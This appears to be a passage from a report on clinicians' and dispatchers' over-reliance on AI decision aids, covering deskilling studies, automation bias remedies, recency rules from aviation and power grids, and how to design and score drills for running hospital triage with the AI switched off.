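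Workload is a more serious objection. The study counted 795 examinations before the change and 1,382 after it, including those with AI. That is 74% more in a similar length of time, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised them because they had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, since a centre that had an unusually good autumn would probably do worse in winter whatever software it used. But this wouldn't explain a fall across all the centres unless the whole autumn had been unusually good.

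Even if AI did cause the fall, it may not have been deskilling, strictly speaking. Doctors with decades of experience would be unlikely to lose a skill in three months while still doing about half their examinations unaided. They may instead have looked less carefully because they had come to expect the AI to mark growths with a box on the screen, and attention should be quicker to restore than skill. The study also found no change in the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, and doctors found eight cancers after AI was introduced, compared with six before.

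### Later studies of working without AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of performance. Between 2021 and 2025, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

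Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The increase from before AI to after its removal disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, so the study found neither deskilling nor learning.

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's comparable figure for adenomas was 0.69, below that range, so the Norwegian doctors probably didn't have a loss as large as the Polish estimate, though they could have had a smaller one. The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

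The studies may also have measured different situations. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians knew the AI was gone and had months to readjust. An outage is closer to the Polish situation, since people suddenly lose a tool they normally have. Neither study measured the first hour after an unexpected loss, which matters most in an emergency.

Some results suggest that AI can help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than trainees taught in the usual way, but it compared only six doctors, using past records. An editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its findings "a reassuring signal".

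Most randomised experiments that take the AI away come from outside medicine. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better on the practice problems, and about as well in the exam as students who had never had AI.

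In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The experiment tested whether people learn a new skill, so it can't show that experienced doctors will lose a skill they already have. It is more relevant to junior doctors who have never worked without an AI tool and may not have learned to do the task unaided.

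A rough calculation shows what deskilling would mean for a clinic if the Polish result were correct. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI help raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Let *a* be the share of examinations in which the AI works. The clinic gains 8.1 points in those and loses 6.0 in the rest, so it breaks even when

8.1*a* = 6.0(1 − *a*), which gives *a* ≈ 0.43.

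A clinic whose software works 99% of the time would be far better off with it overall. Pedersen and colleagues note that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the benefit. If the true gain were only 2 points, the software would have to work in at least 75% of examinations for the clinic to break even, which most clinics could manage. Deskilling is therefore a weak argument against using a reliable tool, but the clinic still has to protect the patients it examines while the tool is down.

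### The nurse who refused to follow a sepsis alert

Over-reliance can weaken a person's authority even when their skills are intact. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

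Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. He warned that the usual rush of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital told the magazine that it couldn't comment on a specific case, but that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

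The account comes from Hart, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done, but it shows how a recommendation became an order. The software had no decision authority, but the protocol required an action when the software issued an alert, and the charge nurse used her authority to enforce the protocol. Hart had the best information but could act on it only by disobeying, so the outcome depended on a doctor being close enough to hear.

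A hospital's protocol could let any nurse who sees a specific danger pause the treatment and call a doctor, who must come within a set number of minutes. Khashu's proposal that clinicians be able to override a tool without penalty should therefore cover nurses too. If the alert is right, a pause delays treatment that sepsis patients need early, so the nurse should have to name the danger, such as a patient's dialysis catheter, rather than cite a general distrust of the computer.

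Staff who receive many poor alerts can also come to distrust good ones. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy still requires staff to check each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be very ill.

### Seattle's dispute over prompts to dispatchers

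Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has monitored all of the Seattle Fire Department's emergency medical calls. When it detects a problem that seems minor, it prompts the dispatcher to send the caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance straight away. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) made this public.

Assistant chief Chris Lombard defended the department by saying that dispatchers have "the ultimate authority" over every call and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that fire chief Harold Scoggins repeated the point to the city council in September.

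Dispatchers' formal authority doesn't show how much the prompts influence them. The department's medical director credited the software with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32%. If the prompts did cause that rise, they changed many decisions even though every dispatcher had the right to refuse them. But dispatchers may have been sending ambulances to people who didn't need them, and the prompts may have corrected this, so the rise doesn't prove over-reliance.

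To distinguish the two, the city would need to know how often dispatchers reject prompts and what happens to the callers they divert. In May the department had no figures on whether the AI improved outcomes. It also doesn't track how long diverted callers wait for an ambulance if a nurse then orders one. Pamela Hogan, a retired woman, waited more than ten hours in 2022 and was later found dead in her home. Her case predates the live prompts, so AI didn't cause it, but it shows how serious the consequences of a wrong diversion can be.

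The University of Washington is evaluating the program. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that critics want the city to suspend it until a public evaluation is complete. The article also describes a 2019 memo warning that the AI could be biased by callers' accents, disabilities or race. The department hadn't addressed the memo before it began using the software on live calls. Its medical director has said he wants to extend the prompts to more serious calls.

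The dispute has mostly been about what happens when the prompts are working. Suppose that with prompts, dispatchers send 132 calls to the nurse line for every 100 they sent before, and the prompts fail during a storm. If dispatchers go back to their old habits, 32 of those 132 calls return to the ambulance queue when ambulances are scarcest. The number could be higher if dispatchers have come to wait for a prompt before diverting anyone. The department could test this by switching the prompts off for an hour on a quiet day and counting the calls dispatchers still divert.

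### Ignoring good advice

People also die because staff ignore correct warnings. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients. An AI system used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict who was at high risk of death. For half the patients, it sent the doctor a report and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 143 patients. The benefit depended on doctors acting on the warnings and was mainly among patients the system had classed as high-risk, whose death rate was about 31% lower.

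Dispatchers may also have missed a benefit from automated alerts. In a Copenhagen trial that Blomberg and colleagues published in 2021, Corti's software monitored calls for cardiac arrest, and its alerts were randomly either shown to dispatchers or withheld. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software alone identified more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but with more false alarms.

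Physicians, too, can gain little from a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* discusses a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have distrusted the model, and some may have asked it poor questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so ignoring them probably does more harm now.

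Neither always obeying a tool nor always overriding it is a good policy. In a hypothetical example, a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 900 of 1,000 patients, a doctor working alone is right for 800, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 260 patients, and the tool will be right for 180 of them and the doctor for the other 80. A doctor who always overrides the tool therefore does worse than one who always obeys it, but the one who always obeys still gets those 80 patients wrong.

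A doctor might instead override the tool only after seeing specific evidence that it lacks, as Hart did with the catheter. If this corrects 50 of the tool's mistakes and introduces 20 new ones, the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 930, more than either could achieve alone. Deskilling would erode this advantage. If the doctor's unaided score falls to 700, the doctor and the tool will disagree about 340 patients, and the doctor will be right about only 70 of them, or 21% instead of 31%.

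### Which remedies work

General training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and the planted errors still misled them. They might have done even worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with.

Better evidence supports showing users how uncertain an answer is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with a similar design. In it, 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three other language models produced these ratings.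 Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is promising, but the true effect could be small, and the trial can't show which of the cues helped. The ratings also depend on other models being available and not making the same mistake. If several AI services failed together, as they did on the morning of 3 September 2026, a hospital could lose both the advice and the check on it.

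Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The format seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats with radiologists. According to the trade summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Doctors are used to such lists, so a hospital that chose the format its staff preferred might choose the wrong one.

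Another approach is to have people record a judgement before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of slowing people down in an online experiment about healthy meals. People in these conditions relied less on wrong advice than those who simply received advice with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so committing first can reduce over-reliance but also make people more likely to reject correct advice.

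In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. This suggests that committing to an initial ranking didn't make them completely unwilling to change it. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the exercise can't show whether committing first helped.

Some evidence from older automation supports training people with planted errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Airports use a similar method during real work. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screener they were fake. A hospital shouldn't plant false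 advice in a real patient's record, because someone might act on it before learning it was a test. It could instead use invented patients in a training copy of the system.

These remedies differ in how much they help once the AI stops. A traffic light beside each recommendation disappears along with the recommendation. Writing down a judgement before seeing the recommendation keeps staff practising the task, though that may not be enough to preserve their skill. It also shows how often staff would be wrong without the system. If a triage nurse takes 15 seconds to record a level before seeing the tool's, and 14 patients arrive each hour, this adds three and a half minutes of work an hour. Once the correct level was known for 500 patients, the department could estimate the nurses' unaided error rate to within about four percentage points.

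Staff could skip the step when a patient is close to collapse or the queue is already too long. The department should log those cases too, because otherwise the nurses' record would cover only calm hours.

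## Keeping authority and competence current

Suppose a hospital names a triage lead, trains her and runs a successful drill, and its AI triage tool fails two years later. She may have taken a job elsewhere, leaving the written record of who holds authority out of date. Or she may still be in the role but, after two years of using the tool, no longer be able to rank the patients in a full waiting room without it.

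Records go out of date suddenly but are easy to correct. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, a successor named today has a 64% chance of still being there in two years, and a list of three successors has only a 26% chance of all three still being there. Anyone who calls the listed numbers can find the errors in ten minutes. Skill fades gradually, often without the person noticing, and only practice brings it back.

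Lapsed authority should also have different consequences from lapsed competence. An overdue review should alert a manager and leave the authority in force, so that a doctor doesn't lose the right to run triage in an emergency because the hospital forgot to renew a delegation. Lapsed competence is a reason to give the role to someone else, provided someone better is available.

### What should trigger a renewal

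Fixed renewal dates are easy to administer, but many important changes happen between them. The table suggests what a hospital could do after each change.

| Trigger | Renewing the record | Renewing competence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Ring every number on the list each quarter | Put each person through an unaided drill each quarter |
| Staff turnover | Replace the name on the day the person leaves | Test the newcomer before adding their name |
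| New AI model or version | Check that the paper form and the conditions for takeover still fit | Retest a few people, and everyone if they do badly |
| Wider role for the AI | Add the new task to the delegation before launch | Measure unaided performance before launch and three months later |
| Failed drill | Move the next qualified person up the list | Retrain and retest |

A new version of an AI system can affect how well staff work without it. A better version leaves them fewer errors to catch, so they get less practice at judging for themselves. A version that uses different inputs can also make the paper form obsolete. As Shelby notes, a model that a firm uses through an outside supplier may change without notice, so the contract should require the supplier to announce updates.

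Staff do a task every day until the AI takes it over. The period before the handover is the last easy chance to measure how well they do the task without it, and the hospital can use the result to set the pass mark for later drills.

Organizations can copy some deadlines from power grid rules. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, in the version that British Columbia adopted, requires grid operators to approve their backup plan every year and update it within 60 days of a change. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* gives employers six months to verify that each operator can do a new or modified task. Six months is too long when an AI tool may be updated several times in that period.

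### What existing recency requirements measure

A recency requirement lets a person keep the authority to do a task only if they have done it within a set period. The table compares several such rules with the looser testing duties of grid companies and hospitals.

| Who | What the rule counts | How often | Does it test work without automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator (US) | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts | Every calendar quarter | No |
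| Pilot carrying passengers (US) | Three take-offs and three landings | Within 90 days | Not specifically |
| Airline pilot (US) | Manual flying exercises in a simulator | Every 24 months | Yes |
| Grid operator | Proof of ability at each task | Once, then within six months of a change | Only if the employer includes it |
| Grid control centre | Two hours of running on the backup | Every year | No, the backup has its own tools |
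| Hospital (US) | Two emergency exercises | Every year | Only if the hospital chooses that scenario |

The reactor rule, *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR (the online US Code of Federal Regulations), measures time at work. A shift counts if the person held a crew position that requires a licence, so an operator could qualify during a quiet quarter in which automatic controls did most of the work. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working independently again. A separate requalification programme tests skill, with an operating test every year.

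Pilots have to show they have done particular tasks. Under eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, a pilot who flies on instruments must have made six instrument approaches in the past six months. The rule doesn't mention the autopilot, so its wording doesn't exclude approaches flown mostly by autopilot. A clause on night vision goggles is closer to what an AI outage demands. Before carrying passengers on a flight with goggles, pilots must have practised changing from aided to unaided flight and back three times in the past two months. A hospital could likewise require staff to practise the switch to working without an AI tool, as well as the work itself.

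Airline pilots have their own 90-day rule, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, which lets them do all three take-offs and landings in a simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must do them under a check pilot, with a simulated engine failure on one take-off. Requalifying is therefore harder than staying current, which seems sensible for someone out of practice.

eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* is the clearest requirement to practise without automation. It requires airline pilots to fly manually at low speed, on an instrument departure and arrival, and after losing reliable airspeed readings. The airspeed exercise resembles silent degradation because the pilot has to work out which instruments to trust.

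Grid operators' NERC certificates last three years, and holders renew them mainly through hours of approved training. Employers must verify operators' ability at each task, but if a task never changes, one successful check can suffice for an entire career. The test of moving to a backup control centre is stricter. The company must record how long the move took, and a test shorter than half an hour is as severe a violation as no test. The company's plan must also include procedures for deciding when to move and specify who has the authority to decide. The test is a good model for measuring a takeover, though the operators move to a second set of screens and alarms instead of working without any.

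The hospital rule, 42 CFR 482.15, sets the loosest standard for individuals. According to the February 2026 text in CustomsMobile's *Title 42*, hospitals must review their plans and retrain staff at least every two years, and one of the two yearly exercises can be a tabletop discussion. A doctor who always works nights could miss every exercise. A hospital that activates its emergency plan for a real event, such as a flood, may skip its next full-scale or functional exercise, even if staff learned nothing about handling an AI outage.

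### How unused skills fade

The general research on skill loss predates modern AI. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles about people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. They had lost almost nothing within a day of training, but after more than a year their average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of the group had at the end of training. People lost more skill at tasks that depended on thinking or accuracy than at physical tasks or those that depended on speed.

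An experienced nurse would probably lose less skill than someone who had just learned a task. Professionals who use automation also keep doing part of the job every day while the system does the rest, so which skills they lose matters more than the average loss.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The researchers graded the pilots' flying and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising instrument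 failures.

The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these thinking tasks. The link is tentative because there were only 16 pilots, and it doesn't show that wandering attention caused the loss of skill. But it suggests that people who keep following what a system is doing may preserve some of the skill they would need without it.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, cite a similar pattern among drivers. People who had relied more on satellite navigation over their lives had poorer spatial memory when navigating without it, and a three-year follow-up had similar results. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence is correlational, so people with a poor sense of direction may just use satellite navigation more.

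One theoretical paper, which presents no new data, distinguishes attention, which a person can recover within a session, from underlying competence, which erodes over weeks to years. People relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but an emergency doesn't leave time to relearn it.

The pilots' results suggest that hospital drills should concentrate on the thinking that the triage tool takes over, such as deciding whom to see next, keeping track of 20 waiting patients and recognising that a reading makes no sense. A nurse who puts in intravenous lines every day keeps that skill whether or not the tool is running. A drill that gives staff a ready-made list of patients to treat would mostly test hands-on skills they have kept.

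### The fallback as a standby component

Engineers have a formula for equipment that sits idle until someone needs it, such as a backup generator. Suppose it fails at a rate of λ per year and nobody notices until the next test. At *t* years after a successful test, the chance that it has failed is about λ*t*. That chance grows from zero to λ*T* over the *T* years between tests, so on average

unavailability ≈ λ*T*/2.

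The same formula can give a first estimate for a human fallback. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five fallbacks lapses each year, so λ is 0.2. Yearly tests then leave the fallback unavailable 0.2 × 1/2 = 10% of the time, and quarterly tests 0.2 × 0.25/2 = 2.5%. A hospital could estimate its own rate from past drills, but it would need many, because four failures in 20 drills are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

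The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate. People are probably more reliable than this assumption implies just after practice and less reliable later. If the chance of having lapsed grows with the square of the time since the last drill and reaches 20% after a year, yearly drills leave the fallback unavailable 6.7% of the time and quarterly drills only 0.4%. Frequent drills would then help far more than the formula predicts. A drill also gives people practice, whereas testing a generator doesn't reverse its wear.

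A perfect test is another assumption, and here people do worse than generators. Suppose quarterly table discussions reveal only half the ways a fallback can lapse, and the hospital finds the rest in a full drill every two years. The fallback is then unavailable for

0.1 × 0.25/2 + 0.1 × 2/2 ≈ 11% of the time,

slightly worse than with a single full drill each year. The easy test adds paperwork without replacing the hard one.

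*T* is also the time between tests of the same person. A department that holds two drills a year and has five shift teams tests each team once every two and a half years. The formula then gives 25%, or about 21% without its approximation. The hospital would record a drill every six months, but most of the staff on duty on a given night might not have taken part in one for over a year.

The formula also assumes that someone repairs a fault as soon as a test reveals it. A month of retraining adds about 1.7 percentage points unless a colleague can cover the role. Adding successors helps less than adding independent machines would, because everyone who works with the same AI tool loses practice at the same tasks.

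### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Writing about British financial firms, Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". In his view, human oversight counts only if there are enough people to do the work, they can do it without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. If a firm has closed its old manual process or let it decay, he calls the fallback fictional and wants the firm to treat this as a serious finding.

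One of his hypothetical firms uses an AI assistant to answer customers and counts its staffed contact centre as the fallback. Managers may see the assistant working well and cut the centre's staff. Suppose 1,000 customers write in each hour and the assistant answers 800 of them. The firm had enough staff for all 1,000 when it launched the assistant, but has since cut them to a level that can handle 300. The written plan hasn't changed, but the centre can now serve fewer than a third of the customers if the assistant fails.

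In another of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model, then scraps the rules and has nothing to go back to. Shelby recommends that the firm plan for leaving the supplier or perhaps maintain a set of rules as a fallback. His examples are illustrations, and he doesn't measure how many firms have fallbacks that exist only on paper. The argument applies well beyond finance, and it is stronger in a hospital because a patient in shock can't wait until the next day for treatment.

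A proposal for chemical plants would turn this argument into a test by requiring each plant to prove that its staff could run it safely for 72 hours without AI. Chemical companies already let AI control some equipment directly. In 2022, the engineering company Yokogawa and the materials company JSR had an AI system run part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days.

Control-room operators could declare an AI emergency themselves. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off, and cybersecurity staff couldn't veto an urgent safety decision. The plant would measure operators' error rate, the share of staff who had taken part in drills, and how long operators took to bring a unit under stable manual control, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes. When the AI returned to service, it would at first only give advice while people continued to run the unit.

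The 72-hour period seems arbitrary. A better one would depend on how long the AI could plausibly be unavailable (about four months for Wuhan's driverless taxis) and how long the service needs to reach a safe state. Many chemical units have independent safety equipment that can shut them down within seconds, so a plant that fails the test could stop production. This would mostly cost money, though shutdowns and restarts carry their own risks. A similar proof would be more valuable for a hospital, because its patients would still need treatment. There seems to be no published study of how well plants that use AI would operate without it.

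### What unaided practice costs

Nurses get the most realistic practice by treating real patients with the tool switched off. If the tool makes nurses more accurate, those patients get worse care, and the harm can far outweigh the benefit of the practice.

Practicing without an AI triage tool can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose an emergency department has 20 triage nurses who choose the wrong level for 5% of patients with the tool and 12% without it. Each nurse works one eight-hour shift a quarter without the tool and sees 10 patients an hour, so these shifts cause 112 extra errors among 1,600 patients. Without this practice, the nurses' error rate during an outage would be 20% instead of 12%. At 99.5% availability, the tool is down for about 11 hours a quarter, and 154 patients arrive in that time at 14 an hour. Practice prevents errors for 8% of them, or about 12 patients, so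 it causes roughly nine times as many errors as it prevents.

That comparison could change if errors did more harm during an outage, when colleagues are too busy to catch them. It also depends on outages being short. A 24-day outage, the average after a successful ransomware attack, would involve about 8,000 patients. Practice would prevent about 645 errors in their care, roughly as many as it would cause in almost six quarters. The case for unaided shifts is therefore weak at a hospital that expects only brief failures and stronger at one that fears a long outage.

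The hospital can reduce the extra errors from practice by keeping the tool running out of sight. The nurse makes the decision, and the software interrupts only if it ranks the patient as much more urgent than she did. If this catches nine in ten of the extra errors, about 11 remain, slightly fewer than practice prevents. But a nurse who knows that the software will catch her mistakes may be less careful, so this isn't quite the same as working alone. Recording a judgement before seeing the tool's answer carries even less risk and can happen on every shift, but it doesn't prepare nurses for the confusion of an outage.

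Simulation avoids the harm to patients and can include events too rare or dangerous to wait for. If 20 nurses each spend two hours a quarter in simulation, it takes 160 hours of their time a year. The main weakness of simulation is that people who enter a simulator expect something to go wrong.

A bank can justify live practice more easily than an emergency department can, provided that staff can still deal quickly with urgent cases such as a stolen card. If the bank turned off its customer chatbot for an hour on a quiet afternoon, most customers would just have to wait longer.

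### A drill with the AI switched off

A hospital could combine these methods by giving nurses short written cases every month and a simulated outage every quarter. Only teams that had passed the simulation would go on to a live switch-off lasting an hour. During that hour, a clinician in another room would watch the AI's hidden output and intervene if a patient was in danger.

The simulated outage could run for 90 minutes in a training room with a copy of the software and 30 invented patients. Extra staff would cover the real department. The tool works normally for the first 20 minutes, then starts to rank patients with low blood oxygen as less urgent than they are. If nobody notices within 15 minutes, the screen goes blank so that the team can still practise the takeover. The physician at the top of the succession list is busy, and the second person doesn't answer the phone.

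There is good evidence for including surprise in drills. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure in a simulator. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way as one another when the events were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same events came unexpectedly. If a drill always starts at the same time with the same blank screen, staff may mostly learn how to pass that drill.

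Staff should know that a drill will take place during the quarter, but not on which shift or what fault it will simulate. When it starts, they must know that it is a drill. The false missile alert in Hawaii grew out of a drill at a shift change, so organisers should avoid holding drills during handovers, begin every message with the word "exercise" and appoint someone outside the drill who can stop it at any time.

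The measures should follow the steps of a real takeover. NERC's training guidance recommends standards that an assessor can measure or observe. The figures below are examples, and a department should set its own based on how soon its patients could come to serious harm.

| What the assessor records | Example pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the first wrong ranking until someone questions it | 15 minutes |
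| Time from the blank screen until someone declares the tool unusable | 2 minutes |
| Time from the blank screen until one person has said "I have triage" and a colleague has acknowledged it | 4 minutes |
| Time from the blank screen until the lead can name the three sickest patients | 10 minutes |
| Critically ill patients whom each nurse ranks as urgent | 16 of 20, including written cases |

The last measure needs the written cases because a single drill has too few critically ill patients to judge anyone fairly. Suppose a drill has six, and a nurse must spot at least five to pass. A nurse who normally spots 90% of such patients would pass 89% of the time, but one who spots only 65% would still pass 32% of the time. With 20 patients and a pass mark of 16, the stronger nurse would pass 96% of the time and the weaker one about 12%.

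The consequences of a failed test depend on who failed. If one nurse fails, she should lose the authority to triage without the tool until she has retrained, worked some supervised shifts and passed a retest. She can still use the tool under normal conditions. The retest should come within a few weeks, because delay leaves a gap in the roster. Managers shouldn't tie her pay to the result, or staff will try to learn the scenario in advance.

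If most of a team fails the drill, retraining individuals is unlikely to be enough. The form may be confusing, there may be too few nurses, or the tool may do so much of the work that nobody on the shift can do it without the tool. Suspending everyone would leave the department with no triage lead, so the hospital should bring in people who have passed, or pair weaker staff with a physician by phone. Until the team passes a second drill, the hospital should plan as if the tool had no fallback, and be ready to divert ambulances as soon as it stops working.
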